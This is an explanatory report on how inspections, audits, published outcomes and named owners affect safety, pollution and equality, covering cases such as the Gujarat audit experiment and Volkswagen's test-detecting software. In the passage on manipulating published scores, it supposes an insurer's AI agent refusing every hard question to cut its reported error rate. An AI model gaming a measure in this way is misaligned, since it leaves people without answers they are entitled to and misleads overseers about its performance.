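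Falling background rates explain England's catheter results well, but not all the surgical ones. In South Carolina, deaths rose slightly at the hospitals outside the programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review, describes a study of more than five million hospital admissions in Scotland from 2000 to 2014. The death rate after surgery fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, by 0.069 while hospitals introduced it and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of that programme may have contributed.

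Three months may have been too short for Ontario's hospitals to learn to use the checklist well. But the short follow-up can't fully explain Ontario's result, because the eight-hospital study began counting outcomes in the first week of use and still found a large effect. A short follow-up matters more where staff have had little preparation, which may have been true of many hospitals facing a provincial deadline.

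Chance and selective publication probably made the early results look too good. The eight-hospital study's death rates correspond to roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, compared with about 780 and 690 in Ontario. Hospitals that see no change also have less reason to publish, whereas Urbach and colleagues included hospitals across the province regardless of their results.

Studies with many outcomes create a similar problem. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which the overall wound infection rate hardly changed, from 3.1% to 3.0%. Of seven specialties, only colorectal surgery improved significantly, with its rate falling from 24.1% to 11.5%. Even if a checklist had no effect in any specialty, seven independent tests would have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁷).

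Combining all the available studies does not easily settle how well checklists work. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 assessment of published meta-analyses, found only three suitable for its purpose. It rejected five others after a full reading, four of which had evaluated checklists other than the WHO's.

In the eight-hospital study, the four hospitals in rich countries are the closer comparison for Ontario. Deaths there fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily have been chance, so Ontario's result for deaths is less inconsistent with the original study than it appears from the headline figures. The results for complications do conflict, because the rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the same four hospitals and hardly changed in Ontario.

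The surgical checklist probably reduces harm when teams carry it out, but by less than the first study implied. Weak implementation is the most likely reason harm fell so little in Ontario, although no one measured how teams there used the checklist during those months.

### How the successful programmes worked

In Michigan, the staff who were supposed to change their behaviour saw their own unit's infection rate regularly. The eight hospitals in the original surgical study also began by measuring their own practice, so local leaders knew which steps their colleagues were missing. Ontario's hospitals had to report the share of operations that used a checklist, but surgeons could not tell from that figure whether fewer of their patients were dying.

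Michigan's programme also made someone who controlled a budget responsible for the problem. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* describes teams that each included a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. In *The Checklist*, a 2007 *New Yorker* article, Gawande reported that only about a third of the units had chlorhexidine when the programme began. Nurses and doctors could not have fixed the shortage by trying harder, but hospital executives had the power to fix it, and within weeks every unit had a supply.

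Successful programmes usually let staff adapt the checklist. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes how the children's hospital achieved its rise to 96%. According to ECRI's summary (2014), staff helped tailor the checklist to the hospital and agreed what each item meant. The hospital had originally expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. Adaptation isn't enough by itself, though. The Copenhagen hospital had also adapted its checklist, expanding it to 28 items, but its teams said fewer than half of them aloud.

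Peer pressure helped in Michigan, where the units had regular conference calls and met twice a year. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues argue in *Explaining Michigan* (2011) that hospitals joined partly because others were joining, and then worked to keep up with colleagues whose opinion they valued. DiMaggio and Powell argued that these same pressures make organisations alike. In Michigan the pressures spread a practice that worked, perhaps because units had to report infections to one another as well as adopt the procedure. South Carolina's programme similarly included training across hospitals and work on culture, according to PSNet. In England, staff were more likely to feel that the government had imposed the programme on them.

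Programme leaders helped to write this explanation of Michigan's success after the fact. The hospitals had also volunteered and introduced the features together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. England copied much of the package, including a checklist meant to help staff challenge poor practice, as *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* explains.

Authority to stop the procedure affects safety most directly, because it lets a failed check change what happens to the patient. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, where Pronovost first tried the catheter checklist, managers authorised nurses to intervene if a doctor skipped a step. The nurses in the Canadian operating theatres had to certify that surgeons had completed the checklist but had no practical way to make them complete it.

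## Independent inspection: what changes when the inspected party loses control of the test

Like the Canadian surgical teams that recorded their own checks, many companies assess their own safety or pollution, or choose and pay the auditor who does. Researchers have studied what happens to emissions, injuries and dangerous buildings when a company loses control of the assessment, and the results are mostly encouraging. However, little changed where outside auditors examined only management procedures, or where extra inspections rarely found violations serious enough to punish.

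### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 its main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all of its roughly 180 member firms to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

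King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required firms to have certain procedures and specialists but set no limit on emissions. A firm could in principle meet the demand for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

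King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found that members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began and improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant when they compared firms with themselves over time, but few firms joined or left in those years, so that comparison had little data to draw on. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had contributed nothing.

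The firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later emissions. For instance, a firm with old, dirty equipment might join to get help and then improve slowly because the equipment is hard to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method uses the fact that a whole firm joins, while each plant pollutes separately. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Pressure on a firm's other plants can therefore help separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

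On this basis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of progress. The estimate assumes that plants in the same firm do not share cleaner technology, which is doubtful for a large chemical company. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in its first decade than that it caused a rise of a particular size. King and Lenox suggest that a rise could happen because membership makes good and bad firms look alike, so outsiders find it harder to put pressure on the bad ones.

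### Certificates that did not measure pollution

The trade association later made members hire independent, accredited auditors. Certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. If the programme's only fault had been a lack of outside checks, emissions at members' plants should then have fallen faster than at other plants.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

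The most likely reason is that the auditors did not require any particular level of emissions. They certified only that a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do not require any particular accuracy from an AI agent. A more favourable explanation is that certification may have had little left to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations already required 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988.

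The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 vary greatly in how thoroughly they implement it. Those that implement it well perform better environmentally than uncertified facilities, but those that implement it poorly do not, and neither do certified facilities as a group. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of facility they are buying from.

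Other evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with a management system based on the standard and 50 without one, and found no significant differences in six areas. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016) found that certification lowered toxic releases among the American makers of transport equipment that released the most. Vidovic and colleagues also describe two careful American comparisons in which certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others. Certification may help most at heavy polluters, which have more to gain from better management.

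### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when auditors measure pollution itself and polluters no longer control the auditors. Since 1996, Gujarat's highly polluting plants had been required to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

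*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

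The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
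3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

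A 20% back-check rate is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If an auditor invents readings for ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance that at least one is back-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

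| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Reported by auditors | Found by back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster of dust readings suggests.

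Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season and reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest or more skilful auditors. It also can't be due simply to the firms having more money, because they would have had that money when auditing the other plants too.

### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For *biochemical oxygen demand*, a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

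Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them were so far above the limit that they could improve a lot and still break it. These plants also had the most to lose from an accurate report. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or had their power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants just above it. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

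The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' poor records. They tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300.

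The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they thought some would fail alone. If auditors got higher pay but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If they faced back-checks but plants still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win customers. If auditors were assigned at random but paid less than the measurements cost, they would still have a reason to invent the results.

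Two patterns give some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system had been falling for months, then jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a back-check. Both patterns suggest that auditors respond to being measured, but neither comes from a randomised comparison, so other events at the time could have caused them.

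### Random safety inspections in American workplaces

Gujarat's auditors were private firms, but in California government inspectors check workplaces for hazards. From 1996 to 2006, the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

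Choosing workplaces at random matters because inspectors often visit just after a bad accident. Injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which makes an inspection then look more effective than it was. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress, raised a similar problem with the federal government's voluntary safety programme. Companies need a low injury rate to join and stay in, so members would look safer than other companies even if the programme had no effect.

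Levine and colleagues measured injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, rather than the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. They chose claims because an inspection doesn't give anyone a new reason to file one. Inspectors often tell a company to keep better logs, however, and it then records more injuries even if no more occur.

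Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (roughly 8% to 40%). The effect appeared to last at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and Levine and colleagues found no sign of lower employment or sales, although the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

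Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. Only about $33,000 of that is lower compensation costs over five years. The rest assumes $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for each dollar of direct cost. That ratio comes from an insurer's survey of executives, so the compensation figure is more reliable.

A larger study of federal inspections by the same three researchers gave a smaller first estimate. It covered 13,251 dangerous workplaces that had entered a federal lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical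 significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or about $4,250 per serious injury avoided.

That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel adjusted for this and found a 9% reduction over five years, close to the California result. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using statistical predictions to choose which workplaces to inspect.

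### When more inspections achieved little

Alongside the audit experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a second one on the regulator's own inspections, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They randomly assigned half of 960 plants to receive more inspections. The plants assigned more inspections had about twice as many visits as the others, but they complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

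The extra visits were spread randomly across plants. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they used complaints, past readings and local knowledge to target the worst polluters. The random visits found fewer extreme violations, and Gujarat's regulator seldom imposed a severe penalty for anything less. Duflo and colleagues modelled how plants and the regulator behaved, and estimated that inspections chosen by the staff reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

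This result is compatible with that of the audit experiment, because the two used randomness for different purposes. The audit experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant couldn't choose a lenient one. The inspection experiment randomly selected which plants got extra attention, ignoring what the staff knew about them. An inspection agency could sensibly make most of its visits to suspicious plants and choose the inspector for each visit at random. A few visits to randomly chosen plants would still help it find problems that the staff don't expect.

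California's random inspections worked better, perhaps because the state had already limited them to dangerous industries and its inspectors could order an employer to correct ordinary hazards.

### Garment factories that passed their audits

For decades, clothing brands in Europe and North America have required foreign suppliers to undergo *social audits*, which are commercial inspections of pay, working hours and safety. The factory often pays for the audit and usually knows roughly when the auditor will come. Two disasters damaged confidence in this system.

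On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (Walsh and Greenhouse, *New York Times*, 2012) reported that the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions, a few weeks before the fire. An Italian company had issued it based on a local subcontractor's inspection. Survivors reported locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. The auditors could not have foreseen arson, but they should have noticed barred windows and too few exits.

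Seven months later, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, and managers sent workers back in. Auditors had inspected at least two of the building's garment factories under a European industry scheme, but its social audits did not cover the strength of the building. The auditors may have answered every question on their list correctly, but the scope of the audits was at fault. A more independent auditor with the same list would probably have missed the danger too.

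Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands paid for engineers to check the factories' fire safety, wiring and structural strength, under a chief inspector whom the factories did not choose. Factories had to make repairs by set dates. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises.

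By October 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found hazards in every one, more than 80,000 in total. They asked for several buildings to be evacuated. These factories supplied brands that commonly demanded social audits, so many of them had presumably passed one. By the end of the first agreement in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. Most factories had missed their original deadlines, and expensive work such as installing fire alarms and strengthening columns took longest.

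It is hard to say how much of this was due to the binding contract. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel programme run by North American brands, did not give unions the same power to enforce its promises. It too used qualified engineers and barred its members from buying from factories that would not make repairs, and it reported a 93% completion rate by the end of 2018. The two programmes shared some factories and counted their own results, so we can't tell from the figures which was better. Both had technical inspections that the factory could not choose, and buyers who would leave if nothing changed.

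In 2020 a Bangladeshi organisation took over the Accord's inspections. Factory owners hold a third of its board seats, which gives the inspected companies some of the influence the Accord had denied them.

### Diesel cars and a test that everyone knew

Sometimes an inspected company controls the result because it knows what the test will be. Before 2017, European regulators measured a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car sat on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes at a mild temperature. The manufacturer could choose which country's authority would approve the car, and it paid the laboratory that tested it.

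Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. From 2014 the European limit for new diesel models was 80 milligrams per kilometre. In *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014), Franco and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, analysed road measurements from 15 diesel cars. On average the cars emitted about seven times the limit, although every model had passed the laboratory test.

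The same organisation commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit, depending on the car and the route. When regulators pressed for an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software could detect a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched on the full emission controls during a test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

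Volkswagen's software was illegal, but much of the wider gap didn't require fraud. A manufacturer could design emissions controls to work well at the temperatures and speeds of the laboratory test, and less well elsewhere. Europe responded by adding a road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A technician attaches portable measuring equipment to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in normal traffic on town roads, country roads and motorways. Each journey is different, so manufacturers can't design a car to pass only one of them.

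At first regulators allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and they later tightened this to about 1.5. Diesel cars approved under the road test have generally emitted far less nitrogen oxide in everyday driving than earlier models. Manufacturers also faced lawsuits, heavy fines and city bans on older diesels, so the test doesn't account for all of the improvement. The road test applies only within certain limits, such as those on temperature and hard acceleration, and a car may still pollute more outside them. Since 2020 national authorities have also had to test a sample of cars already on the market, which makes it riskier for manufacturers to prepare only the car that goes to the laboratory.

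### Four choices in the design of an inspection

People often describe an audit as independent if an outside firm carries it out. These programmes suggest four more precise questions.

| Programme | Who chooses the inspector? | Who pays? | Does the inspected party know when? | Who re-checks the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The company | The company | Yes | An accreditation body |
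| Gujarat audits, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat audits, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Yes for audits, no for back-checks | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
| California inspections | The state | The state | Generally no | Federal officials oversee the state agency |
| Bangladesh Accord | The Accord | The brands | Matters little for columns and exits | Brands and unions see the reports |
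| European diesel tests before 2017 | The carmaker | The carmaker | Yes | National authorities, rarely |

Selecting the inspector and paying for the inspection are easy to confuse because the same company usually does both, but they can be separated. A plant could pay its fee into a central fund and have no say in which auditor came. That would probably remove most of the pressure on the auditor, since the plant couldn't withhold the money or take its business elsewhere. If a fund paid but the plant chose, auditors would still compete to be lenient. If only one of the two can change, taking away the plant's choice of inspector therefore looks more valuable, although no study here tested the two separately. Rotating auditors also has a drawback where they need months to learn a client's business, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

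**Advance notice** matters most for things a company can change quickly. Plants in Gujarat knew the date of the audit under both systems, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. A factory owner can unlock a fire exit an hour before a visit but can't strengthen a column in that time. A company that knows the test can also prepare without knowing the date, as the carmakers did, so an inspector may need to vary the test as well as the timing.

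Ordinary certification is weakest at checking the auditors themselves. An accreditation body may review an auditor's qualifications and files without repeating the audit. Gujarat's back-checkers measured the same pollutant at the same chimney, so a false reading had a good chance of showing up as a difference between the two results. They also came from colleges that were not allowed to audit plants of this type, so they had no clients among the plants to protect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the arrangement might weaken after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

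None of the four choices helps if the inspector measures the wrong thing, as the certifiers of Responsible Care and the social auditors at Rana Plaza did. The choices also do not guarantee that anyone will act on the result. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article drawing on King's research with Lenox, lists impartial evaluation as only one requirement of effective self-regulation. The first is outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, strong enough to discipline the members.

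## Published outcomes, named owners and the threat of enforcement

An independent inspector can find that a factory is dangerous, but the factory becomes safer only if somebody changes it. Some regulators publish what they find so that workers and customers can react. Some employers put a specific person or committee in charge of a goal. Governments and industry bodies threaten enforcement against organisations that break their promises. Each approach has worked somewhere, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

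### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

OSHA, the US federal agency for workplace safety, cannot visit most of the workplaces it regulates. In 2016 it and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1% of about 8 million workplaces. OSHA also publicises some of the worst cases. In April 2009 it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release about the plant's missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

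OSHA's regional offices had their own rules about press releases until May 2009. Headquarters then told them to issue one whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study the effect of publicity. Employers just above and just below it had received similar fines, but OSHA publicised only those above. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine down to just below it.

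Johnson's 2017 draft reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% drop, at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Serious accidents nearby also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so employers apparently reacted more strongly to publicity about a neighbour than to an inspection of their own workplace.

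In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft's conservative estimate was at least 40, so the figure evidently depends a lot on the assumptions used.

Neighbouring employers may have feared embarrassment, or they may have learned that inspectors were active in the area. Johnson compared places with strong and weak trade unions and found that employers improved only where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff belonged to one. News about inspectors should have worried employers in both kinds of place, so Johnson concludes that they mainly wanted to avoid costly reactions from workers, such as demands for safer conditions or higher pay. This conclusion is less secure than the main result because areas with strong unions differ from other areas in many ways.

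The best objection to the policy is that this mechanism may now be weaker. According to an American Economic Association summary of the study, unions have lost power and local newspapers are struggling, which could reduce the effect of press releases. A regulator that only lists its fines on a website workers don't read should not expect the results Johnson found.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

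In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but until then restaurants didn't have to show customers the result.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before 1998 a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

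The fall in admissions was crucial to the argument because higher scores alone couldn't show that kitchens were cleaner. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business. A fall in illness seemed to rule that out. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

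Ho and colleagues had accepted the result themselves until they designed a trial of restaurant grades for the Seattle area. They noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. When they extended the Californian data, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had occurred in Southern California just before grading began. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Salmonella cases then fell across the region as the outbreak ended.

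| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as the rate in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied the original model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and estimated an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

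Jin and Leslie's model also wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. They used the other disorders, such as ulcers, as a comparison because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. In the rest of Southern California, admissions for food poisoning fell by about 17% after January 1998, while other digestive admissions rose by about 9%. With these counties as the comparison group, the model predicts a fall of about 5% for both. Admissions in Los Angeles changed by nearly the same amounts as in neighbouring counties, but compared with that prediction, food poisoning seems to fall unusually fast and other disorders seem to rise unusually fast. Together the two errors produce an apparent benefit of about 24%.

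When Ho and colleagues let each illness follow its own trend, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly an 18% reduction in illness to a 22% increase, so grades may still have prevented some illness, but the data are too noisy to show it.

In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defend the original conclusion because admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they also report that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which shared the outbreak. The grades might have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up too, which would hide the benefit. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

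They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Restaurants evidently had something to gain from a better grade, but without the health result it is again unclear whether they earned it by cleaning their kitchens.

### When publication invites manipulation

An organisation can often improve a published score without improving its work. This is especially tempting when a small difference in the score brings a large reward. Restaurants in Los Angeles had average revenue of very roughly $350,000 a year, so the 5% difference in revenue between an A and a B was worth about $17,000 a year. An inspector who gives a restaurant 89 points when an A requires 90 can cost the owner that much, and the owner may well be standing beside her when she decides.

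*Fudging the nudge*, an earlier study of restaurant grades by Ho, found grade inflation in San Diego. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it also found that inspectors' scores in New York were inconsistent. Inconsistent scoring is a problem even if nobody cheats, since a restaurant has less reason to invest in hygiene if its grade depends largely on who inspects it.

Organisations can also choose which cases the measure will cover. Ho and colleagues cite a study of published report cards on heart surgery, which concluded that the cards did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Similarly, suppose the insurer's agent gets 1% of 90,000 easy questions and 20% of 10,000 hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. If the insurer had to publish that rate, it could reduce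 the figure to 1% by having the agent refuse every hard question. This would be an improvement if a claims specialist answered those questions instead, but the published rate would be 1% even if nobody did.

OSHA's press releases were less vulnerable to manipulation because the inspectors worked for OSHA, employers didn't know the cutoff, and Johnson measured the benefit at other workplaces. Ontario's surgical checklist rates had none of these protections, because the hospitals produced the figures themselves. A regulator publishing a measure can reduce the risk by having outsiders collect the data and by avoiding sharp boundaries between grades. It could also publish how many cases the organisation left out.

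### Making someone responsible for a goal

Managers who agree with a goal may still neglect it if it is nobody's main job. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested this on equality at work. They followed 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Larger employers must report the sex and race of their managers to the government every year, so the researchers had yearly figures for the outcome. They asked each workplace when it had adopted each of seven common equality programmes.

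Three of the programmes made someone responsible for diversity. An *affirmative action plan* sets annual goals for hiring and promoting women and minorities, and federal rules require the official in charge to have authority, resources and access to top management. Other workplaces appointed full-time diversity staff, or a committee drawn from several departments. The remaining programmes trained managers to recognise bias, rated them on their record, or offered women and minorities mentors and networks.

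| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
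| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The table shows the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A 19% rise in the odds would take a group from 20% of managers to about 23%. Only committees and full-time staff preceded gains for all three groups. Yet by 2002 just 19% of the workplaces had a committee and 11% had full-time staff, while 39% trained their managers.

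Some of these gains were small in absolute terms. After the average workplace set up a committee, black women's share of its managers rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. In a workplace with 90 managers, that increase equals about a third of one person. The data also combine all managers above first-line supervisors, so they cannot show whether anyone reached the top jobs.

The best objection is that workplaces were not assigned their programmes at random. An employer may set up a committee because it has already decided to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between workplaces. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted the programme, and checked whether something had changed two or three years before adoption. The results held up, which makes a change in management's priorities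 a less likely explanation, but these checks can't detect a change that happened in the same year the committee was set up.

Edelman's earlier data had been less favourable to equal opportunity offices. Kalev and colleagues had a median of 25 years of data for each workplace and could control for other programmes, so their study was better able to detect a gradual effect. But they recorded only whether a committee or post existed, so they could not compare committees that could change a promotion decision with those that could only report on it.

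All 708 workplaces in the study already had to count their managers by sex and race, so the findings suggest what a responsible person can add when the outcome is known. They provide little evidence about what that person can achieve without such figures.

### Companies that adapted their methods

Strictly enforcing a procedure may make means-ends decoupling worse if the procedure doesn't work. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* compares four anonymised multinationals that had run programmes to benefit communities or the environment, using 81 interviews and 70 public documents. The researchers judged 13 programmes by whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought the goal had been achieved, and accepted the beneficiaries' view when the two groups disagreed.

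Programmes at a mining company, SouthMining, and a water company, WaterCo, mostly achieved their goals. Local managers there found out what was happening in each community and adapted the programme accordingly. Programmes were more likely to disappoint at another mining company, NorthMining, and a tobacco company, TobaCo, where headquarters collected information from across the business and used it to make practices uniform.

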